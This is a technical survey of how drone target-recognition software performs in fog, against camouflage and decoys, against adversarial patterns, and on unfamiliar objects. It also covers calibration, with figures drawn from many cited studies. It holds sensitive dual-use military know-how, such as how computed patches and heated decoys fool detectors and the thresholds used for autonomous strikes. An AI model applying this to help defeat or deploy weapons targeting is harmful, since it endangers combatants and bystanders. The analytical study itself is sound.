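Cleaning the images can also worsen the results of a detector that already works well in fog. In another video, a small YOLO11 trained only on foggy pictures scored 0.96 in the thickest fog but 0.65 after cleaning. Cleaning also takes computing power that a small board may not be able to spare.

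### Declining to act in poor visibility

A drone could also be programmed not to attack when visibility is too poor. The fog table gives a rough idea of the benefit, since the fog-trained detector's precision is at least 90% up to the fifth fog level but 52% at the tenth. Both figures would be lower in areas where targets are rare.

It is hard to tell how thick the fog is during a flight. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest checking conditions in flight and note that a light sensor could detect darkness cheaply, but they did not test such a system. Fog, dust and smoke are harder to measure because their density can vary between the drone and the target, and a lack of detections does not show that visibility is poor.

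Another approach is to change the threshold with the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested this on road scenes, with a target of missing no more than 20% of objects. A single threshold for all weather missed the target in fog, while separate thresholds met it in all weather in one of the paper's datasets. The separate thresholds produced from 1.6 to 117 false alarms per picture across the conditions tested. A car with a driver may tolerate some needless braking, but no weapon could use a threshold that admits so many false alarms.

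The same paper gives a rule for deciding which detections to keep, which can be made stricter to reduce false alarms. If a user would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, the software should keep a box only when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). If a weapon's user considers one wrong strike ten times worse than one missed target, λ is 0.1 and the box needs a probability of at least 91%. The rule requires a true probability, which a raw confidence score may not provide, especially in weather missing from the data used to calibrate it.

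A stricter confidence threshold also does not protect bystanders the detector misses. In haze or dust, the detector may still score a large truck above the threshold while missing the people beside it. Raising the threshold for people would make it miss more of them, so protecting them requires a minimum visibility, based on how well the detector finds people in those conditions.

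## Experiments with camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

Soldiers can try to deceive a drone's recognition software with camouflage, decoys or adversarial patterns. Camouflage makes a target resemble its surroundings, which causes the software to miss it. A decoy imitates a target and causes false alarms. An adversarial pattern is a printed design generated by a computer to make a neural network fail, usually by missing a person or vehicle. Each exploits a different weakness, so software that copes with one may still fail against another.

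### Hiding people and equipment

Camouflage designed for human eyes also works, at least in part, on neural networks. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025), a Dutch study, compares human observers with YOLOv4-tiny, a compact detector. The researchers pasted a figure in various camouflage suits into photographs of sandy bushland and of a city, and recorded the detector's confidence. Six people then searched 64 of the pictures for the figure.

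Matching the suit's colours to the background lowered the detector's average confidence from 0.77 to 0.63. People's search times also rose, from 0.67 to 0.88 seconds in the bushland and from 0.86 to 0.94 seconds in the city. People generally took longer to search pictures with low confidence scores, with a correlation of −0.65.

The pattern on the suit affected the detector more than it affected people. The detector's average confidence was 0.85 for plain suits and 0.55 for suits with irregular blotches of many sizes, but the blotches made no clear difference to people's search times. One high-contrast version was especially hard to detect at close range, probably because it broke up the outline of the body. In the city, the detector's confidence for this figure rose with distance. Flying closer to check a doubtful target may therefore not help against some patterns.

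These are confidence scores, which don't convert directly into detection rates. The researchers accepted any detection that scored above 0.0001, far below any threshold a weapon could use. They also filmed a real soldier in Dutch woodland uniform walking through a forest. The detector found the soldier in the vast majority of the 950 frames, though kneeling or hiding partly behind a tree affected the result considerably. People found the soldier in 0.5 to 0.75 seconds on average. All the pictures were taken from the ground, so they don't show how well the same clothing works against an overhead camera.

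*Research on Camouflaged Human Target Detection Based on Deep Learning* describes a collection of 1,000 images cut from about 60 internet videos, each showing one to three camouflaged people. The researchers kept the clearer frames, which probably makes the test easier. The collection has no empty scenes, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector would report a soldier in a wood with nobody in it.

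*Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* (Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small field trial in which 23 Czech military students observed six objects from 180 to 360 m away, including a vehicle under a net, a mortar covered with grass and two decoy mortars. The students looked with the naked eye, then with optical and thermal instruments and through a small drone that a person flew by hand. The reported success rate was 92% for the naked eye, 70% for a thermal scope and 65% for the drone, the lowest of the seven methods.

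The paper's figures don't fit together well. It says grass and branches were almost 90% effective at hiding the mortar from the naked eye. If that means nine observers in ten missed it, the average success rate over the six objects could not exceed 85%, even if every observer found the other five. The conclusion also ranks the thermal scope among the two best instruments, although it came second to last in the results. The trial took place on one clear February day, with little foliage. It suggests that a view from a drone doesn't automatically give people an advantage over camouflage, but it doesn't provide a reliable miss rate, and it didn't test recognition software.

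The Dutch researchers point out that movement reveals camouflaged figures to both people and machines, so these tests of mostly still figures show camouflage near its most effective. Even so, CSIS lists difficulty tracking camouflaged targets among the technical problems that have slowed the use of AI in Ukraine.

### Decoys on both sides in Ukraine

A decoy copies features its maker has chosen, unlike an ordinary object that fools a detector by chance. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. In *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, Litnarovych relays a report by the British forces' broadcaster BFBS on Viktor Talanov, a former designer of bouncy castles and hot-air balloons whose inflatable decoys Ukraine uses. Crews can set up most of these inflatables within minutes and move them often, as they would real launchers.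 Many contain heat sources so that they also resemble real equipment in thermal images.

Russia has put inflatable fighter jets on northern airfields and fake T-72 tanks in Ukraine. Ukraine has used decoy drones and mock Starlink terminals, which draw fire away from real communications equipment. Decoy makers are considering smoke generators to imitate engine exhaust and electronics to emit false radio or radar signals.

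People fall for these copies too. Russian footage has repeatedly shown drones hitting what looked like M270 rocket launchers, at least one of which was an inflatable made by Talanov. Against a lock-on drone, a decoy only has to fool the pilot. It can be useful even when the pilot suspects a trick, because checking takes time.

Some deception involves adding a fake part to a real weapon. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia has fitted mock R-60 air-to-air missiles to its Shahed attack drones, after real ones appeared on some Shaheds in late 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says the mock-ups are meant to intimidate Ukrainian aircraft and attract interceptors. Even if a detector correctly labelled the drone a Shahed, its users could still overestimate the threat. Beskrestnov says Ukraine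 needs to find a way to tell the fake missiles from real ones.

### Whether software can tell a decoy from the real thing

Ukraine's defence ministry claims that software on its longer-range drones distinguishes decoys from real equipment by geometry, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry gave no figures for how often this works.

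In the summary of its study, CSIS says AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but it also lists them among the most pressing challenges for target recognition because they confuse both algorithms and operators. These statements could both be true at different times, if a model is trained to reject one design and then encounters a new one. But CSIS also says that AI in Ukrainian drones was still limited to basic recognition and tracking, which fits the second statement better. CSIS gives no measurement to support either statement, and no published test seems to give the share of decoys that a drone's software rejects.

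The three cues are plausible, but each has limits. A good inflatable copies the geometry, at least from a distance. Surface texture is visible only from very close. With the wide daylight camera from the earlier example (1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view), a seam or crease 5 cm wide would stay invisible until the drone was about 32 m away, where one pixel covers 5 cm. A drone flying at 30 km/h covers that distance in about four seconds. A longer lens would show the seam sooner, but the software would still have to choose an object to approach before it could inspect the surface.

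Thermal imaging can expose an unheated decoy, but it is less useful against one with its own heater, unless the hot areas are in the wrong places. A rule that rejects cold vehicles would also reject real ones that had been parked for hours.

Any test of the ministry's claim would therefore have to report both the share of decoys the software accepts and the share of real vehicles it rejects. Suppose the software faces 100 launchers and 100 decoys, and rejects 80 of the decoys but also 20 of the launchers. If the drones attack everything that remains, 80% of strikes hit a launcher, compared with 50% without the filter. With 400 decoys and the same software, 80 decoys would get through and the share would fall back to 50%. An army can thus offset a fairly good filter by inflating more decoys, which cost a fraction of the real equipment.

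### How a computer designs an adversarial pattern

Russian forces have also painted vehicles with high-contrast zebra stripes. According to Euromaidan Press, experts say the stripes are meant to confuse models that have learned normal vehicle shapes and camouflage. The Dutch result with the high-contrast suit makes this plausible, but there is no published measurement of the stripes' effect on these vehicles. The stripes would also make a vehicle easier for a person to spot, and a model trained on enough examples could learn to associate them with Russian vehicles.

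Unlike such stripes, an adversarial pattern is calculated for use against a specific detection model. Software places a trial image on vehicles or people in many pictures and runs the detector on each. It calculates how small changes to the image's colours would alter the detector's confidence, makes the changes that lower it, and repeats the process many times. Researchers vary the size, angle and brightness so that the pattern doesn't depend on a single view. They also discourage colours that a printer can't reproduce and specks too fine to print.

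Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, proposed adversarial patterns as an alternative to hiding equipment under nets. They reasoned that software that failed to detect an aircraft on the ground would never alert an operator to it. The pattern could then work even if a person would have recognised the aircraft at once.

Designers calculate an adversarial pattern from the inner workings of a particular model, so it may not work on a different network that relies on other features. Distance weakens the pattern because fewer pixels cover it. From 500 m, a decal 2 m wide would be fewer than 3 pixels across in the wide camera's picture, leaving little more than its average colour. A slanting view squashes the design, and sun or shade changes its colours. A printed colour pattern also does little against a thermal camera.

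### Digital tests on clothing and vehicles

In a digital test, researchers add the pattern to pictures by computer, so it has perfect colours and sits exactly where they want. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *VFACamou* with clothing meant to hide people from drones. Their system generates a pattern, wraps it around a three-dimensional model of a person and adjusts the lighting to match the background. It varies the pose, distance and viewing angle, and favours common military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. The table gives the share of people each of eight detectors missed at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

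| Detector | Pattern designed against Faster R-CNN | Pattern designed against YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |

Faster R-CNN detected only 7% of people wearing the pattern designed against it. The paper gives no rate for ordinary clothes, but the same detector found 97.3% of people wearing an older adversarial pattern, so it probably detected nearly everyone without a pattern. The new pattern also worked well on several detectors it wasn't designed against, but less well on the YOLO family, which includes most detectors small enough for a cheap drone.

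Training the pattern with people at several sizes raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate from 59% to 93%, which shows how much a pattern's effectiveness can depend on the distances it was trained for. The viewing angles in training were only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. These angles suit a low drone looking ahead, but the results don't show how well the pattern works against a drone looking straight down. The evidence that the clothing blends in is a rise in its colour-similarity score from 64% to 75%.

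Adversarial patterns on vehicles can work partly by covering some of the roof, not only through their computed design. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added patterns to pictures of cars seen from above. A computed roof pattern cut the mean average precision (mAP) of the detector YOLOv3 from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so almost three quarters of the drop occurred without a computed design. Woo and Lee attribute most of the drop to the computed patterns. Their other measure supports this better, as the detector's scores fell by an average of 73% with the computed pattern and 29% with the random one.

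In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used simulated drone pictures to test computed decals on four detectors and several segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. They compared every result with that of a same-sized decal without a computed design. The computed decals caused at most 2.6 percentage points more misses by the detectors than the comparison decal did.

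Some segmentation models were easier to fool, but the effect depended heavily on the drone's height and camera angle. With the camera looking nearly straight down, one model lost 69% of the vehicles it had previously outlined correctly when the drone was 19 to 30 m up, 18% at 30 to 40 m, 7% at 40 to 50 m and 4% at 50 to 63 m. Across all heights, this share fell from 29% when the camera pointed within 10 degrees of straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees. It varied less with the light, from 11 to 17% at different times of day.

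Shrestha and colleagues also showed why published examples can look more alarming than the average result. When they fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 pictures, with no limits on its colours, the model lost an average of 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. This method is impractical in the field because every frame a drone might record would need its own decal. A single pattern designed for all the vehicles made the model lose 6.5%, and a printable one 3%.

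### Printed patterns filmed from above

Physical tests are smaller and their results conflict. Yan and colleagues printed their pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed one person from a drone. They report that it stayed effective as pose, angle and distance changed. The paper gives the success rates for five detectors only in a chart and describes no comparison with ordinary clothes. It also doesn't give the drone's height, so the result is hard to apply to any particular use.

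The most detailed outdoor test on full-size cars is *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers put printed sheets on or around three cars and filmed a street from a height of about 40 m and a car park from a drone at about 60 m. For cars parked in the sun, a roof sheet on the street cut the detector's average score by 75% for a grey car and 72% for a white one. In the car park, the reductions for the same cars were 49% and 25%. The smaller effect in the car park may partly reflect the greater height, but the researchers had also designed different patterns for the two places.

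A lower score doesn't always mean a missed car. A car that normally scores 0.95 would still score 0.71 after a 25% cut, well above a threshold of 0.5. The outdoor trials had no random or plain sheets for comparison, even though random patterns had lowered scores in the digital tests by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. Woo and Lee's 2026 paper reprints these physical results, so it isn't a second outdoor test.

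In digital pictures, strips on the ground around a car reduced scores more than a roof pattern did, but the roof pattern did better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips must line up exactly with the car, and that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb this alignment, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) placed printed patterns in desert scenes to try to fool detectors trained on aerial and satellite pictures. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they described these physical attacks as "entirely ineffective".

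Tests on model cars have also produced mixed results. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers covered a 1:18 scale car with a computed pattern and report success rates of 66 to 73% against three groups of AI models. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast vehicles and took 21 pairs of pictures, with and without the decal, at distances equivalent to their simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in every picture. With so few pairs, the decals' true success rate could still be as high as 13%. The researchers had expected 12% from simulation, and at that rate the decals would fail in all 21 pairs about 7% of the time. The decal did work once at closer range.

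The outdoor tests on real cars show that patterns can reduce a detector's confidence when filmed from low heights. There is much weaker evidence that they reliably hide a vehicle from an unfamiliar detector at the distances where drones usually search. A net or a tree is still the safer choice for anyone who doesn't know which software the drone is running, since it also hides the target from human operators.

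### Defences and the adversary's reply

The clearest measured protection against an adversarial pattern is to use a detector that the pattern's designer didn't have, but this doesn't always work. In Yan and colleagues' digital test, a pattern designed against YOLOv8 made YOLOv8 miss 67% of people and YOLOv9 only 14%, but it made Mask R-CNN miss 79%.

According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software, which makes it harder for Russia to copy from a captured drone. Encryption should also make it harder to design an adversarial pattern against the exact model the drone uses. But CSIS reports that many developers build on open-source vision models, which an adversary can also download. A pattern designed against the public version might still work on the modified one, but no published test shows how often it would.

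Woo and Lee propose several other defences that they did not test. Software could look for abnormal patches on vehicles, compare detections across frames or combine several detectors. They also cite a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which found that how well a defence locates a patch may be a poor guide to whether the detector recovers the object underneath.

Shrestha and colleagues likewise list defences without testing them. They warn that methods that find patches by their fine, noisy detail may miss a smooth printable decal. They also warn that a defence can get too much credit for restoring detections if any decal would have caused much of the loss, so its test needs a plain decal for comparison.

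Ukrainian engineers counter decoys and camouflage mainly by retraining their recognition models on new battlefield images. CSIS says they have to repeat this as the enemy changes its methods, but gives no figure for how much accuracy an update restores or how long the gain lasts.

The reply that every defence is temporary is therefore a sound warning, but nobody has measured how quickly each side counters the other. The speed probably depends on the type of defence. A software update could make a computed pattern useless overnight, and its owner might not find out until a drone struck. A decoy maker who learns that the software looks for engine heat can add a heater. Telling the heated decoy from a real target may then require a better camera, which takes longer to supply than new software and adds to the cost of every drone.

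## Experiments with objects the model was never trained on

Most of what a drone flies over is neither a target nor a decoy. A model trained to recognise tanks, trucks and artillery also has to process images of tractors, excavators and burnt-out buses, which belong to none of its classes. If the model labels one of these objects as a target, an autonomous weapon could attack it. Researchers have seldom measured from the air how often such mislabelling happens, so much of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs and radar.

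### Why a fixed list produces confident errors

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, which can be any number. The softmax formula turns these into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) ÷ [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the raw score for class k, and K is the number of classes on the list. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 1, even when the picture shows none of them. The invented example below uses a model with three classes and a picture of a tractor.

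| Class | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.93 |
| Truck | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| Car | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The tractor's score of 0.93 as a tank depends only on the differences between the three raw scores. It would stay the same if all three were 5 points lower, even though that would mean much less evidence for every class. At best, 0.93 is the probability that the object is a tank, assuming it belongs to one of the three classes.

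Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network gives very high confidence to some inputs that look nothing like its training data. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network made of them divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores change linearly. If someone multiplies all the pixel values of a picture by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. One raw score then almost always grows faster than the others, and the probability of that class approaches 1. In the tractor example, doubling the raw scores would raise the tank's probability from 0.93 to 0.996, and tripling them would raise it to 0.9998.

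Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise in this way, then forced it back into the permitted range. Their four normally trained networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

The theorem is less relevant to a tractor, which looks fairly similar to the vehicles in the training pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, so this remedy is also less relevant to a tractor.

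### Open-set recognition

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem a formal definition. In open-set recognition, some classes appear only after training, and the software must either name a known class or answer "unknown". They measure how open a problem is with this formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

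A model trained on three classes, all of them targets, has an openness of zero if it is used only on those three. If it is used over ground with 50 kinds of object, the openness is 66%. The formula does not measure how similar the classes are, so it misses the possibility that one kind of tractor could cause more false alarms than twenty kinds of tree.

Their definition balances two risks. Empirical risk is the error on the training examples. Open space risk is the share of possible inputs accepted as targets that lie far from any real target in the training data. A model that only learned a boundary between tanks and trucks can have low empirical risk but high open space risk, because it accepts anything on the tank side of the boundary, however strange. The best model minimises open space risk plus a constant times empirical risk. A smaller constant makes the model reject more strange objects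 but also miss more real tanks.

A detector can also treat the unknown object as background and draw no box. Training encourages this, because the detector learns to ignore everything that people left unlabelled. But Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, point out that no training set can include every kind of object to ignore. They took detectors trained on 20 everyday classes and tested them on pictures of other things, including elephants. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. RetinaNet scores each class separately, so its scores don't have to add up to 1, but it still reported a cow at 0.77. The YOLO detectors of the time also scored whether a box contained any known object, and this score was often high for unknown objects too.

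Tests can also make detectors look better at handling unfamiliar objects than they are. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) notes that the usual tests mix objects absent from the training images with objects that appeared there unlabelled. A detector trained on footage with tractors in the background may have learned to ignore those tractors, but not a combine harvester that never appeared in the footage.

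*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested how often Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR mislabel or miss unknown objects, using pictures that contained none of the classes the detectors were trained to find. The detectors were most likely to give a known class's name to objects that resembled a known class, such as foxes for a detector trained on dogs. They usually drew no box around very different objects. The researchers also added methods for rejecting unknowns, set to keep 95% of known objects. These methods flagged about 14% of the similar unknowns and 3 to 9% of the most different ones.

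For a weapon, the main danger is unfamiliar objects that resemble targets, such as a tractor, which looks much more like an armoured vehicle than a tent does. Ignoring a tent is usually harmless, unless there are people inside whose presence should stop an attack.

### Ways to reject unknown objects

A reject option lets a drone leave an object alone when the software can't name it, and the law of war also calls for restraint when there is doubt. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), researchers usually compare reject options by setting each one to accept 95% of known objects and then measuring the share of unknown objects it also accepts. Nobody seems to have published this figure for a drone's camera flown over unfamiliar vehicles.

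The simplest method rejects any object whose highest class probability is below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this assumes unknown objects get low probabilities, but the tractor in the example does not. Boult and colleagues describe the same flaw in *Learning and the Unknown*, where they write that "uncertain is not unknown". Hein and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, including cars and trucks. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known pictures, the method also accepted 67 to 82% of unknown ones, depending on which collection they came from.

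Another method measures how far an object lies from the known classes. The network turns each training picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the software calculates the average list for each class. It then measures how far each new object is from the nearest average, allowing for how much that class normally varies. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which applies this to drones' radio signals, sets the limit for each class at

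limit = mean distance within the class + 3 × standard deviation

If tanks in the training set have a mean distance of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 7, three standard deviations above the mean. A tractor at a distance of 9 counts as unknown, but one at 6.5 counts as a tank. Distance rules also do little against a good decoy. *Towards Open Set* (Bendale, 2016) uses a related idea in OpenMax, a layer that adds a probability of "unknown" to the network's output.

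Rules meant to reject unfamiliar objects can also reject familiar ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applied a distance rule to radar images of vehicles, set to flag about 1% of images like those in training. On a related set of images of known vehicles, it flagged 48% to 92%, depending on which of four trained models the researchers used. The models identified the vehicles well on average, so a drone using this rule would have rejected many targets it could recognise.

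Distance rules are also hard to apply to some small detectors. YOLOv8 has no set of features that belongs to just one box, so Montoya and colleagues couldn't use distance rules with it and tested only methods based on its output scores.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The software runs all of them on the same picture and averages their scores. If five networks score the tractor as a tank at 0.93, 0.40, 0.88, 0.35 and 0.54, the average is 0.62, and a threshold of 0.7 would reject it. This works only if the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake. Running five networks instead of one would also cut the speed to about a fifth.

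A substitute that takes less computation is to train one network and run it several times, switching off different units at random each time. According to *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Dhamija and colleagues found that this made Faster R-CNN worse at handling unknown objects.

The last method also trains the network on outliers and penalises it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues used random noise as the outliers. In a stronger version, they first altered the noise to make the network as confident as possible about it. The table gives the share of unknown pictures that the network trained on ten classes accepted, again when it accepted 95% of known pictures.

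| Unknown pictures | Normal training | Noise as outliers | Altered noise as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers | 78% | 15% | 12% |
| Objects from 100 other classes | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| Classrooms | 67% | 68% | 68% |

Training on noise solved the problem for noise and nearly solved it for house numbers, but it made no real difference for classrooms or for the 100 classes of other objects, which include tractors. *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, 2023) reports a similar limit with real photographs as outliers, where two open-set methods worked well on the kinds of outlier used in training but only partly on others. Developers could probably teach a detector to reject tractors by collecting pictures of them, but they would have to anticipate every other kind of machine as well.

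These methods can also err in opposite directions on the same image. *HOpenCls* (2025) compared several on an image of farmland recorded in many narrow colour bands. Some, including the simple score threshold, recognised too few of the unknown crops as unknown, while others, including one trained with outliers, rejected too many known crops.

### Known vehicles from unfamiliar angles

A vehicle type can be in the training data and still look unfamiliar if the training images show it only from other angles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this with radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The network learned 30 types from two viewing heights and the other 10 from only one. Shaya then tested it at the height missing for those 10, and repeated the experiment until every type had been in the group of 10.

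| Gap in viewing angle | Correct when all 40 types lacked the test angle | Correct when only these 10 lacked it | Labelled as one of the other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71% | 69% | 26% |
| 30° | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 45° | 22% | 9% | 90% |

At the two larger gaps, the network did much worse on the 10 types when it had seen the other 30 from the test angle. Shaya suggests that it learned to associate the angle itself with those 30. If so, adding footage of enemy tanks from directly overhead to the training data could make a detector more likely to label other vehicles as tanks from that view. Shaya calls the errors confident but reports only labels, not confidence scores, and the network could not answer "unknown".

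A background can mislead a network in a similar way. On a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, Shaya blanked out the vehicle and most of the ground around it. A network trained and tested on the remaining strip of ground still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network could therefore mistake an unfamiliar vehicle for a target partly because the vehicle is in a familiar field.

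Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each new image with the angles in the training set and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A drone usually tracks its height and where its camera points, so it could run the same check and not attack in that case. Nobody appears to have tested this with an ordinary camera.

### Calibration

If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of its reports with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, testers sort the reports into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its precision. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual formula for detectors:

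calibration error = sum over groups of (share of reports in the group) × |average score − precision|

The invented example below has 200 reports on familiar pictures and 200 with the same scores in a new region.

| Score range | Reports | Average score | Correct, familiar pictures | Correct, new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 31 (62%) | 20 (40%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 39 (78%) | 28 (56%) |
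| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 94 (94%) | 72 (72%) |

On the familiar pictures, the gaps are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, for a calibration error of 0.015. In the new region, they are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.23, for an error of 0.225. The top group meets the 91% standard on familiar pictures, which was calculated earlier for a user who considers a wrong strike ten times worse than a miss. In the new region, 28% of the top group's reports are wrong, and the scores do not reflect this higher error rate.

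Unknown objects can have the same effect even if the detector handles its targets as before. If the drone flew over farmland and mistook 50 tractors for targets, adding 50 false reports to the 100 in the top group, only 94 of the 150 reports, or 63%, would be right. The calibration test could not have predicted this if it contained no tractors.

The standard correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every raw score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. They choose T to make confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled pictures. With T = 2, the model's confidence that the tractor is a tank falls from 0.93 to 0.73, but tank is still the top class.

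*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that temperature scaling assumes the labelled pictures used to set the temperature, T, resemble those the detector will process in use. After domain shift, a detector can be overconfident about some classes or object sizes and underconfident about others, and one value of T can't correct both. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that calibration is also generally worse at the edges of a picture than in the middle.

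*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested a small network on handwritten digits from an unfamiliar collection. Temperature scaling lowered the network's calibration error only slightly, from 5.41% to 5.18%. The paper's own method, designed for shifted data, lowered it to 1.66%, and an ideal correction lowered it to 0.16%. Much of the error is therefore correctable in principle, at least for digits.

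Higher accuracy can also come with worse calibration. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a thermal person detector the measured temperature difference between each person and the surroundings. This raised its mAP by 0.022 compared with using greyscale values. But its calibration error was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when the researchers shuffled the temperature differences between people or removed their absolute scale. Temperature scaling, a method of adjusting the detector's confidence scores, removed only part of the extra error.

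### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, so a user can ask them about anything with a name. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found that recent models correctly classify 83 to 85% of a standard set of everyday photographs without training for that task. TNO's experiment with partly covered vehicles showed that they can also recognise some military equipment.

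Open-vocabulary detectors do much worse at finding objects in pictures taken from above. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) gave five of them the names of 80 classes and tested them on 3,592 aerial and satellite pictures. None had been trained on aerial pictures. The table shows four of the five.

| Detector | Parameters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
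| OWLv2 | 428 million | 31% | 25% |
| LLMDet | 435 million | 44% | 7% |
| YOLOE | 26 million | 37% | 2.0% |
| YOLO-World | 60 million | 42% | 1.5% |

The fifth model, Grounding DINO, found 0.3% of the objects when it had all 80 names to choose from, and up to 3.9% when it had only the names of objects in the picture. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between names is the main problem, but the view from above must also be a large part of it, because the model still missed at least 96% of the objects when given only the right names. *OS-W2S* (2025) attributes the field's slow progress to an extreme shortage of aerial pictures with written descriptions.

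Users of these detectors must also anticipate unfamiliar objects. If they list only "tank" and "truck", the detector can label a tractor as one of the two. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using YOLO-World only to find vehicles and other movable objects, then passing each cropped picture to a larger model. The larger model could name the object freely or choose from a list that included "novel".

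On road scenes from visible and thermal cameras, the three commercial models labelled 55 to 65% of objects correctly, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters labelled 30 to 43% correctly, and CLIP, an older and much smaller model, labelled 5 to 11% correctly. The classes were ordinary ones such as cars and pedestrians, so the test is better evidence of how models handle unusual images than of how they handle unusual objects. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's commercial models would probably do much better.

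But those models run in data centres, and a drone can't reach them once jamming has cut its link. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 2,700 times the size of YOLO11n. It would only have to label a few cropped pictures instead of every frame, so it is more practical than that ratio suggests, but it would still need a larger and more expensive computer than most cheap drones carry. YOLOE is closer to the right size, at ten times the size of YOLO11n, but it found only 2% of the objects in the aerial test. Training it on aerial pictures would probably help, but its results would then depend on what those pictures contain, as any other detector's do.

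## Studies of training data from combat video and synthetic images

A detector learns to recognise tanks and trucks from training images, and suitable aerial images of military targets are hard to get. Ukraine and Russia now supply developers with large amounts of combat video, and researchers generate synthetic images of equipment they have few photographs of. Combat video and synthetic images can both raise a detector's average scores, but they do little to help it in situations that the images don't show.

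### Why suitable pictures are scarce

Public sources have few pictures of most military equipment. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) used a TNO collection of 959 web photographs covering 15 types of armoured vehicle, howitzer and military truck. There are about 64 pictures of each type, and most are close-ups. Armies have far more footage but keep most of it secret. In January 2026, Ukraine launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform for training military AI. Only Ukrainian companies could use it at launch. This was mainly because the data was sensitive, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026) in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*.

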